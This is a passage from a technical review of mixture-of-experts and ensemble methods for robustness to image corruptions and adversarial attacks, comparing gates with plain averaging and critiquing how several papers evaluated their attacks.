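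Such a gate can hurt performance when it picks the wrong expert. *Hierarchically Decoupled Mixture-of-Experts for Robust Traffic Sign Recognition in Complex Driving Scenarios* (2026) describes a system that picks one expert for each scene, and tests the system by adding noise to the gate's scores until the gate chooses wrongly. The lightweight expert can't handle small signs, and the bad-weather expert may distort the features of clear images. *Robustness of Mixtures of Experts to Feature Noise* finds that specialists in its linear model have an advantage, particularly when the noise is stronger at test time than in training, but only if the gate keeps choosing correctly.

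Soft weights let a gate combine experts instead of choosing just one. *Bridge Damage Detection from Low-Light UAV Imagery via Degradation-Aware Mixture-of-Experts Enhancement* (2026) uses them to repair dark drone photographs before a detector looks for damage. For each image, a learned gate weights three experts, which handle noise, colour and fine detail. A dark and grainy picture can use several experts, so no single one has to match the whole corruption.

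*The Mean is the Mirage* (2026) merges the parameters of several specialised models anew for each unlabelled batch. The weights are set by a rule based on the entropy of the models' predictions, rather than by a trained gate. On medical and natural images, this was more robust than merging with equal weights, which often failed when the test data came from very different sources. The paper lists the reliance on entropy as a limitation, because a model can be confidently wrong on data very unlike its training data.

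### Speech and text

Detectors of synthetic speech face a different problem, because a detector may meet recordings from a speech generator that did not exist when the detector was trained. *MoLEx* (Pan, Sailor and Wu, 2025) adds low-rank experts and a learned router to a pretrained speech model. Training updates only the selected experts, which preserves the general speech features from pretraining and reduces the computation needed to adapt the model.

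*HiMoLE* (Jiang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) applies low-rank experts to language models whose test data differ from their training data. It arranges the experts and the routing in a hierarchy, trains in two phases and adds a loss that encourages the experts to differ. On three language tasks, the system lost less accuracy on unfamiliar data than earlier low-rank methods and also did better on familiar data. Both results are encouraging, but they come from the whole design, not the gate alone.

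A separate method, also called *MoLEx* (2025), treats the layers of a language model as experts. With random noise added to the inputs, its accuracy was 64.0% on a question-answering task and 70.9% on a sentiment task, compared with 63.1% and 69.3% for ordinary low-rank fine-tuning. On the other tasks, the noise lowered both methods' accuracy to chance level.

Gates may help even when nobody assigns the experts to particular kinds of corruption. *MoE-RBench* (2024) compared language models with gated layers to ordinary ones on sentences rewritten in unfamiliar styles. The gated models were consistently more accurate on these, even when compared with larger ordinary models that did better on the originals, so the total number of parameters can't be the only explanation.

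### Familiar and unfamiliar corruptions

Few papers report accuracy on both seen and unseen corruptions, but the available figures show a large gap between the two. In the tests of MoRE described earlier, the fog specialist was 40 points less accurate on snow than on fog, and the snow specialist was 21 points less accurate on fog than on snow. The problem can occur even with closely related corruptions. Earlier work cited in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* found that training on one type of blur was not enough for other types.

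Robustness transfers better within some groups of corruptions. Saikia and colleagues found that training on contrast changes also reduced errors on fog, frost, brightness and some kinds of noise, but increased errors on blur. This supports specialising ensemble members by frequency, with some exceptions.

Benchmark scores can overstate robustness to unseen corruptions if the training and test corruptions overlap. Saikia and colleagues trained on Gaussian noise and contrast, which are among the 15 corruptions in ImageNet-C. Diffenderfer and colleagues trained half of each deck on Gaussian noise, which is also in CIFAR-10-C. The overlap covers only one or two corruptions, so it can't fully explain either result. Yeo and colleagues avoided the problem by removing overlapping corruptions from their test.

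A newer method makes it possible to compare progress on two sets of corruptions. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Suppress and Diversify*, improve a single network during training by keeping the filters whose outputs change least under corruption and replacing others with flipped or shuffled copies of them. The method has no experts or gate and adds no computation at test time. The table gives mCE on ImageNet-C and on ImageNet-C̄, a later benchmark with different corruptions:

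| Training | ImageNet-C, before | ImageNet-C, after | ImageNet-C̄, before | ImageNet-C̄, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 76.7 | 72.4 | 79.4 | 78.2 |
| ResNet-50, modern recipe | 66.5 | 61.5 | 66.1 | 65.0 |
| AugMix | 72.8 | 68.1 | 74.8 | 75.4 |

The method lowers mean corruption error (mCE) by 4 to 5 points on ImageNet-C, but by about 1 point or not at all on the newer ImageNet-C̄. VGG19, an older network, is an exception and improved more on ImageNet-C̄. Still, a gain on ImageNet-C alone is weak evidence of robustness to corruptions in general.

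Current networks still make many errors on corrupted images. ConvNeXt-base, a much newer network than ResNet-50, had 84.0% clean accuracy and an mCE of 53.6 on ImageNet-C with a modern training recipe. Yang and colleagues lowered its mCE to 50.7, which is still about half of AlexNet's errors, but lost about one point of clean accuracy. The single ResNet-50 that Saikia and colleagues used as a baseline in 2021 also had an mCE of 53.6, thanks to heavy data augmentation, although its clean accuracy was only 75.8%. Their pair of specialists had an mCE of 47.9, lower than that of the improved ConvNeXt-base.

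## Whether the gate does better than averaging, and how far the tests can be trusted

A mixture may beat a single network because of its extra parameters, its varied experts, its training procedure or its gate. Most papers on robust mixtures report only the combined effect. Xu and colleagues, for instance, compared a system of six ResNet-18s with single ResNet-18s. To measure the gate's contribution, researchers have to remove the gate and keep everything else the same.

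### Comparisons that isolate the gate

Suppose a mixture of four experts has 55% robust accuracy and its best expert has 48% alone. If the same experts with equal weights reach 54%, the gate accounts for one of the seven points gained over the best expert. If fixed weights, fitted once on held-out images, reach 55%, adapting the weights to each input adds nothing. If one network with four times the parameters also reaches 55%, separate experts weren't needed. If a perfect selector would reach 75%, better routing could still add up to 20 points.

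Few papers report any of these comparisons. *Strength in Numbers* (Grefenstette, Stanforth and colleagues, 2018) includes a test of a single model of equal size, and *ReForge* (2026), a paper on video streaming, reports how well a perfect selector would do.

| What replaces the gate | What the difference measures | Papers with the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | Value of unequal weights | Pavlitska and colleagues; Grefenstette and colleagues, without figures; Yeo and colleagues, on corruptions; Veselý and Jitaru, without attacks |
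| Fitted fixed weights | Value of adapting to each input | Bai and colleagues, under PGD |
| Perfect selector | Room for better routing | *ReForge*, for whole datasets |
| One model of equal total size | Value of separate experts | Grefenstette and colleagues, for an ensemble without a gate |

Feng and colleagues tested their gate by replacing it with a random choice of experts, which is easier to beat than an average. Zhang and Wang argue that routing suits their experts better than averaging, because experts that are weak against an attack would dilute the prediction of the strong one. However, they mainly compare their method with two methods that produce a single network. They also exclude extreme specialists from the mixture, which should make averaging less harmful.

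Gating and averaging should each be tested with their own attack, because images that fool the gated mixture may not fool the average. Experts trained together with a gate may also depend on its weights, so switching to equal weights afterwards could put averaging at a disadvantage. A fairer comparison uses an ensemble trained with equal weights from the start.

*A Theoretical Framework for Modular Learning of Robust Generative Models* gives an idea of when adaptive weights should matter. Suppose each expert covers a separate kind of data. If expert $k$ has error $\epsilon_k$ on its own kind and a fixed weight $\lambda_k$, the mixture's loss there is $\epsilon_k-\ln\lambda_k$. To keep the loss at or below $\delta$ on every kind, each weight must be at least $e^{\epsilon_k-\delta}$. The weights add up to 1, so

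$$\delta\;\ge\;\ln\sum_k e^{\epsilon_k}.$$

With nine equally good experts, fixed weights add at least $\ln 9\approx2.2$ to the loss on the worst kind of data. A gate that recognises the kind of data avoids this added loss. In classification, though, a higher loss need not change the predicted class. If eight experts spread their probabilities evenly across the classes, the average still predicts the same class as the ninth. Adaptive weights matter most when the other experts are confidently wrong, which is what an attacker tries to cause.

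*ReForge* shows how little a gate may have to gain. Its five experts are existing algorithms that choose a video's picture quality as connection speed varies. On the kinds of network used for training, picking the best expert for each dataset improved the quality score by only 0.0025 over always using one algorithm, Pensieve. Picking the best expert for each video might have improved it more, but the learned gate did worse than Pensieve. On four unfamiliar datasets, the ranking of the experts reversed, and the gate scored far below RobustMPC, which had been among the weakest experts in training.

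### An adversarially trained average

Grefenstette and colleagues trained wide residual networks on CIFAR-10 and attacked them at a budget of 8/255. They formed pairs by averaging the probabilities of two networks. In one pair, the networks were trained separately, each on attacks against itself. In another, the networks were trained together on attacks against their averaged output. They also tested a single, wider network with about as many parameters as a pair.

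| System | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network, ordinary training | 95% | 9% | 4% |
| Pair, ordinary training | 95% | 38% | 2% |
| One network, adversarial training | 84% | 45% | 44% |
| One wider network, adversarial training | 85% | 47% | 47% |
| Pair, trained separately | not reported | not reported | 47% |
| Pair, trained together | 87% | 52% | 52% |

The pair trained together beat the wider network by five points, so splitting the parameters between two networks helped. It also beat the separately trained pair, which has the same structure, by five points. This supports the earlier argument for attacking the whole mixture during training.

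Grefenstette and colleagues also tried a gating network and found that it performed about as well as the plain average. They did not describe the gate or give figures, so it is unclear whether they meant clean accuracy, robust accuracy or both. The ensemble members had the same design and data, and at first differed only in their random initial parameters. A gate might help more with experts trained for different tasks.

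Still, the networks came to differ. In an ensemble of four, the members' clean accuracies ranged from 49.0% to 79.1%, while the ensemble reached 87.6%. Under the strongest attack, the best member had 43.9% accuracy and the ensemble 49.7%. Averaging probabilities under a cross-entropy loss gives the log-mixture loss with equal weights, so some competition between members is expected.

Grefenstette and colleagues suggest that each member is more confident on the images it handles robustly. They did not test this, but it would explain why a gate added so little. A confident member already has more influence on the average than an unsure one, as in the calibrated ensembles of Kumar and colleagues.

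Their checks on the attack were thorough for 2018, before AutoAttack existed. To rule out gradients that vanish in the softmax, they attacked the logits and kept doubling the number of steps until accuracy stopped falling. This lowered the four-member ensemble's accuracy from 52% to 49.7%. An otherwise identical ensemble that averaged logits had an accuracy of 48.7%.

The ordinary pair had no defence, yet it kept 38% accuracy after 20 steps of PGD. Its accuracy fell to 2% after 500 steps, so a short attack can make a mixture look more robust than it is.

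### Traffic scenes with and without a gate

Pavlitska and colleagues ran the most detailed published comparison of gates and averages under attack. Their experts for urban roads and highways had no adversarial training. They scored the results by mean intersection over union (mIoU), which measures how well predicted regions match the labelled ones. For each class, the number of pixels in both the predicted and labelled regions is divided by the number in at least one of them. The score is the average over the classes, with a maximum of 100.

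The table shows results for DeepLabv3+, the better of the two network designs under the per-image attacks. The l-infinity budget was 0.05, or about 13/255. PGD ran for ten steps on each image, while the universal attack used a single perturbation for all images.

| System | No attack | PGD | Universal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network trained on both road types | 39.44 | 1.04 | 3.60 |
| Urban expert alone | 42.51 | 1.10 | 4.70 |
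| Average of the two experts | 34.23 | 1.28 | 1.20 |
| Simple gate | 42.85 | 1.20 | 3.30 |
| Class-wise gate | 44.35 | 1.32 | 1.20 |
| Class-wise gate with an extra layer | 44.26 | 2.78 | 1.10 |

Without an attack, the simple gate beats the average by 8.6 points. The highway expert scores only 20.47 on the combined data, yet averaging gives it as much weight as the urban expert. The urban expert alone, with a fixed weight of 1, comes within 0.34 points of the simple gate, so most of the gate's lead over averaging doesn't require adapting the weights to each input. The class-wise gate beats the urban expert by 1.84 points, which is better evidence that learned weights help on clean images.

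Under PGD, the best gated model scores 2.78 and the average scores 1.28. Both scores are too low to be useful in practice, since even the gated model has lost 94% of its original score. Nearly all of the difference comes from an extra convolutional layer that processes the weighted sum, which the ensembles don't have. Without this layer, the class-wise gate scores 1.32, 0.04 above the average.

The universal attack casts doubt on even this small advantage. An attacker who can choose a new perturbation for each image could also use the universal one every time, so PGD should lower the score at least as far. But the best gated model scored 2.78 under PGD and 1.10 under the universal perturbation. Its true score against a per-image attacker is therefore at most 1.10, and by the same argument the score for averaging is at most 1.20. Ten steps of PGD were evidently too few to rank these systems.

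Pavlitska and colleagues conclude that mixtures are more robust than ensembles in most cases. Their results under the universal attack are mixed, and all eight gated models (four per network design) scored below the single network of the same design. With the second design, FRRN, gates also brought almost no improvement under PGD. The best gated model scored 0.75 and the average 0.55.

Other tests are also inconclusive. In *Robust Experts*, some single experts did better under PGD than the gated network they belong to. Bai and colleagues' gate did slightly better than a fixed weight, but they compared the two only under PGD. Adaptive weights have a clearer advantage on corruptions, where Yeo and colleagues found that weighting predictions by their estimated uncertainty worked better than weighting them equally.

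### *Divided We Fall* and an attack that seems too weak

*Divided We Fall*, Meymani and Razavi-Far's nine-expert system, has some of the highest reported accuracy figures for a softly gated mixture. On CIFAR-10 it reached 91.19% clean accuracy and about 64% under PGD. The table compares it with other systems that Meymani and Razavi-Far trained themselves. The FGSM attack uses a budget of 0.03, and PGD uses a slightly larger one of 8/255 (about 0.031).

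| System | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 50 steps | PGD, 100 steps, 3 restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ordinary training | 92.35% | 40.97% | 36.95% | 37.07% |
| ResNet-18, trained on PGD | 87.99% | 41.46% | 58.26% | 58.05% |
| Synergy-of-Experts | 81.69% | 60.27% | 62.31% | 62.03% |
| AdvMoE | 88.27% | 40.88% | 44.01% | 42.47% |
| *Divided We Fall* | 91.19% | 74.76% | 64.37% | 64.20% |

The ordinary ResNet-18 in the first row has no defence, yet it keeps 37% accuracy under PGD. Running the attack for longer barely lowered its accuracy, which was 37.72% after ten steps and 36.95% after fifty. Seven other undefended networks in the same experiments kept between 38% and 47%. At the same budget, Xu and colleagues measured 0.00% for an undefended ResNet-18, and Bai and colleagues measured 0.10%. Since eight networks of different designs all show unexpectedly high accuracy, the problem probably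 lies in the attack or its settings.

The second row is also anomalous, because the network trained on PGD has 41.46% accuracy under one step of FGSM but 58.26% under fifty steps of PGD with a larger budget. If both budgets use the same scale, an attacker with the larger one could reuse the FGSM images, so the network's robust accuracy is at most 41.46% and PGD missed many perturbations that fool the network. Synergy-of-Experts and AdvMoE also had higher accuracy under PGD than under FGSM, though by smaller margins.

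One possible explanation, though only conjecture, is that the code adds the perturbation after normalising the image. Normalisation subtracts an average from each colour channel and divides by a standard deviation of about 0.2, so a change of 8/255 on the normalised scale changes the original pixel values by only about 1.6/255. However, Meymani and Razavi-Far state that they clip attacked images to the range from 0 to 1, which fits pixel values before normalisation. Another possible explanation is vanishing gradients in the cross-entropy loss. The published figures cannot show whether either explanation is correct, but running the same code with a different loss and measuring the largest pixel change in the saved images probably could.

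The problem may extend beyond this paper. Han and colleagues' tests of Immunity and Meymani and Razavi-Far's paper both include an undefended GoogLeNet with 95.01% clean accuracy. Under 20 steps of PGD, accuracy fell to 38.10% in the first and 38.59% in the second. The two papers may have used the same trained network, and their attacks may share a weakness.

On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, AdvMoE had 42.68% accuracy after 50 steps of PGD but 8.13% after 100 steps with three restarts, while *Divided We Fall* had about 64% in both cases. Restarts can explain little of AdvMoE's drop, since its accuracy was 8.33% after 100 steps without them. Its accuracy had fallen by less than five points between 10 and 50 steps, and on CIFAR-10 the longer attacks lowered it by less than two points. Either the shorter attacks made AdvMoE look much more robust on SVHN than it is, or the table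 contains an error.

Meymani and Razavi-Far give several reasons to rule out obfuscated gradients. They differentiate through the gate and all the experts, the system involves no randomness at test time, and accuracy falls as the attack gets stronger. These precautions are necessary, but falling accuracy is not enough, because accuracy also fell with attack strength for the undefended networks that PGD failed to break. Their "adaptive" attack averages the gradient over one random draw, which is the same as ordinary PGD with 100 steps when the system has no randomness. They report no results for AutoAttack, a gradient-free attack, or an attack that steers the gate towards the expert first trained on clean images.

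None of this proves that the mixture is less robust than its competitors. A stronger attack would probably lower the scores in every row of the table, and it might leave the ranking unchanged.

Even with sound attacks, the experiments could not isolate the gate's effect. The single-network baselines have about a ninth as many parameters as the mixture, and Meymani and Razavi-Far leave ablations to future work because retraining many versions would take too many resources. But setting all nine weights of the trained system to 1/9 and attacking the result would be an informative test that needs no retraining.

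### Combining weak defences

Several ensembles without learned gates had similar problems. He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, asked whether combining several weak defences makes a strong one. They attacked three such combinations with full knowledge of the design, and measured the average l2 length of the smallest successful perturbations they found.

The combination closest to a mixture of experts is specialists+1, by Abbasi and Gagné. It has one classifier for all classes and others that each handle a subset of classes that attacks often confuse. If every classifier responsible for a class agrees on it, the system returns that class. Otherwise it takes a vote and treats low agreement as a sign of tampering. Warren He and colleagues attacked the system by minimising the summed losses of all the relevant classifiers. On handwritten digits, they fooled all of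 these classifiers at once on every image they tried. The average perturbation was 2.50, which is 81% larger than for a single classifier.

They also combined three detectors of adversarial examples, and flagged an image if any of the three did. This raised the required perturbation on CIFAR-10 from 0.11 to 0.18, which is still far below the l2 budget of 0.5 that researchers commonly use. One reason is that the detectors shared weaknesses. Adversarial examples made against either of two detectors also fooled the third in more than 90% of cases.

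A third defence compares the classifier's predictions for the original image, a version with fewer colours and a smoothed version. On digits, fooling the combination took a 23% larger perturbation than fooling colour reduction alone. On CIFAR-10, the attack found smaller perturbations for the combination (0.601) than for colour reduction alone (0.945). Adding a component shouldn't make a defence easier to fool, so the attack on colour reduction alone probably didn't find the smallest perturbations that would work.

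Meng, Su and colleagues, in *Ensembles of Many Diverse Weak Defenses can be Strong*, disagree with the general conclusion. Their framework, described in *ATHENA* (2020), trains each classifier on images altered in a different way and combines many of them. They argue that two or three alterations are rarely effective against every attack, but that a larger and more varied set can cover the gaps. That is plausible if the attacker targets one classifier, but when the attacker targets them all, variety helps only if no single perturbation works on most of them. Gagné, who co-designed specialists+1, later wrote with Philippon in *Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes* (2023) that most ensemble defences remain vulnerable to adaptive attacks.

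These results suggest caution about mixtures whose experts differ from one another but are each fragile. They don't rule out a robust mixture of adversarially trained experts, which are not weak defences in this sense.

### "Ensemble everything everywhere"

A more recent defence, *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024), looked strong even under AutoAttack. It feeds a network several noisy copies of an image at different resolutions. It also attaches a classifier to each of many internal layers, because an attack that fools the last layer often leaves earlier ones unaffected. Its reported accuracy at a budget of 8/255, without adversarial training, was about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100.

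A rule called CrossMax combines the classifiers. It subtracts each classifier's highest logit from all its logits, then subtracts each class's highest resulting value across the classifiers from all the values for that class. Each class's score is the median of its resulting values, or the $k$-th highest if the classifiers are within one network.

Suppose two classifiers give deer a logit of 3 and dog a logit of 1, and an attacker has made a third give deer 0 and dog 40. Averaging the logits favours dog by 14 to 2. Subtracting each classifier's highest logit from both of its logits gives 0, 0 and −40 for deer, and −2, −2 and 0 for dog. Subtracting the highest value for each class then changes nothing, since that value is already 0. The median is 0 for deer and −2 for dog, so deer wins.

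CrossMax has no learned parameters, but for each input it takes each class score from the classifier whose score has a set rank, such as the median. It therefore resembles a class-wise gate with hard routing and has the same problem with gradients. In the example, small changes to the third classifier's logits don't affect the medians, so an attacker can't use the gradient to work out how to fool that classifier further.

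Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the defence with its official code and attacked 100 images from each dataset. They strengthened the attack in steps:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| PGD on a version that averages logits | 32.6% | 22.2% |
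| The same, with gradients averaged over random draws | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| The same, with more steps and draws and another loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

From the fourth row on, the perturbations were computed on a network that averages the logits, then tested on the actual defence. This change alone lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 21 points. A hard gate can be tested in the same way, by computing perturbations on the plain average of the experts and applying them to the gated model.

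Jie Zhang and colleagues also tested the original attack by retraining the network's last layer so that every image was certain to have an adversarial example nearby. The attack found one only 60% of the time, which showed that it was too weak without their needing a better attack for comparison.

The first version of the re-evaluation also had an error. It reported accuracy near zero, but the code ran up to 20 rounds of attack and measured each round's budget from the previous round's output, so the total change could reach 160/255 instead of 8/255. Fort (2025) found the error and described it in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*. The table above comes from the corrected version. The researchers who ran the re-evaluation now recommend saving the attacked images and checking both the budget and the accuracy with a separate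 program.

In a preliminary result, Fort measured over 20% accuracy on CIFAR-100 for a stronger version of the defence under a correctly limited attack, which is less than half of the 48% first reported. Fort also argues that some successful perturbations change what people see. When a lecture audience had to choose from a few classes, most labelled an attacked picture of a house as a road, as the model did. If such perturbations were common, standard tests would underestimate robustness. But Fort shows only two such pictures, and Jie Zhang and colleagues found that other successful perturbations had no recognisable content.

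### Checks for a reader

The following checks need only a paper's tables and its description of the attacks:

- Find the accuracy of an undefended network under the same attack. On CIFAR-10, with PGD at 8/255, it should be close to zero.
- Compare weaker attacks with stronger ones. Accuracy should not rise with more steps or a larger budget, and the number of steps should be high enough that adding more changes little.
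- See whether the attacks include AutoAttack, a gradient-free method and one designed for the gate. In the video experiments of Wang and colleagues, only the stronger attacks revealed that the gate was the weaker part.
- Look for the mixture's union accuracy under separate attacks on the whole system, on the experts with the gate's weights held fixed, and on a plain average.
- Look for the same experts with equal weights and with fitted fixed weights, and for a single model of similar total size.
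- Check whether the lead is larger than the variation between training runs and the sampling error. With 100 test images and an accuracy near 50%, the sampling error alone is about five points.
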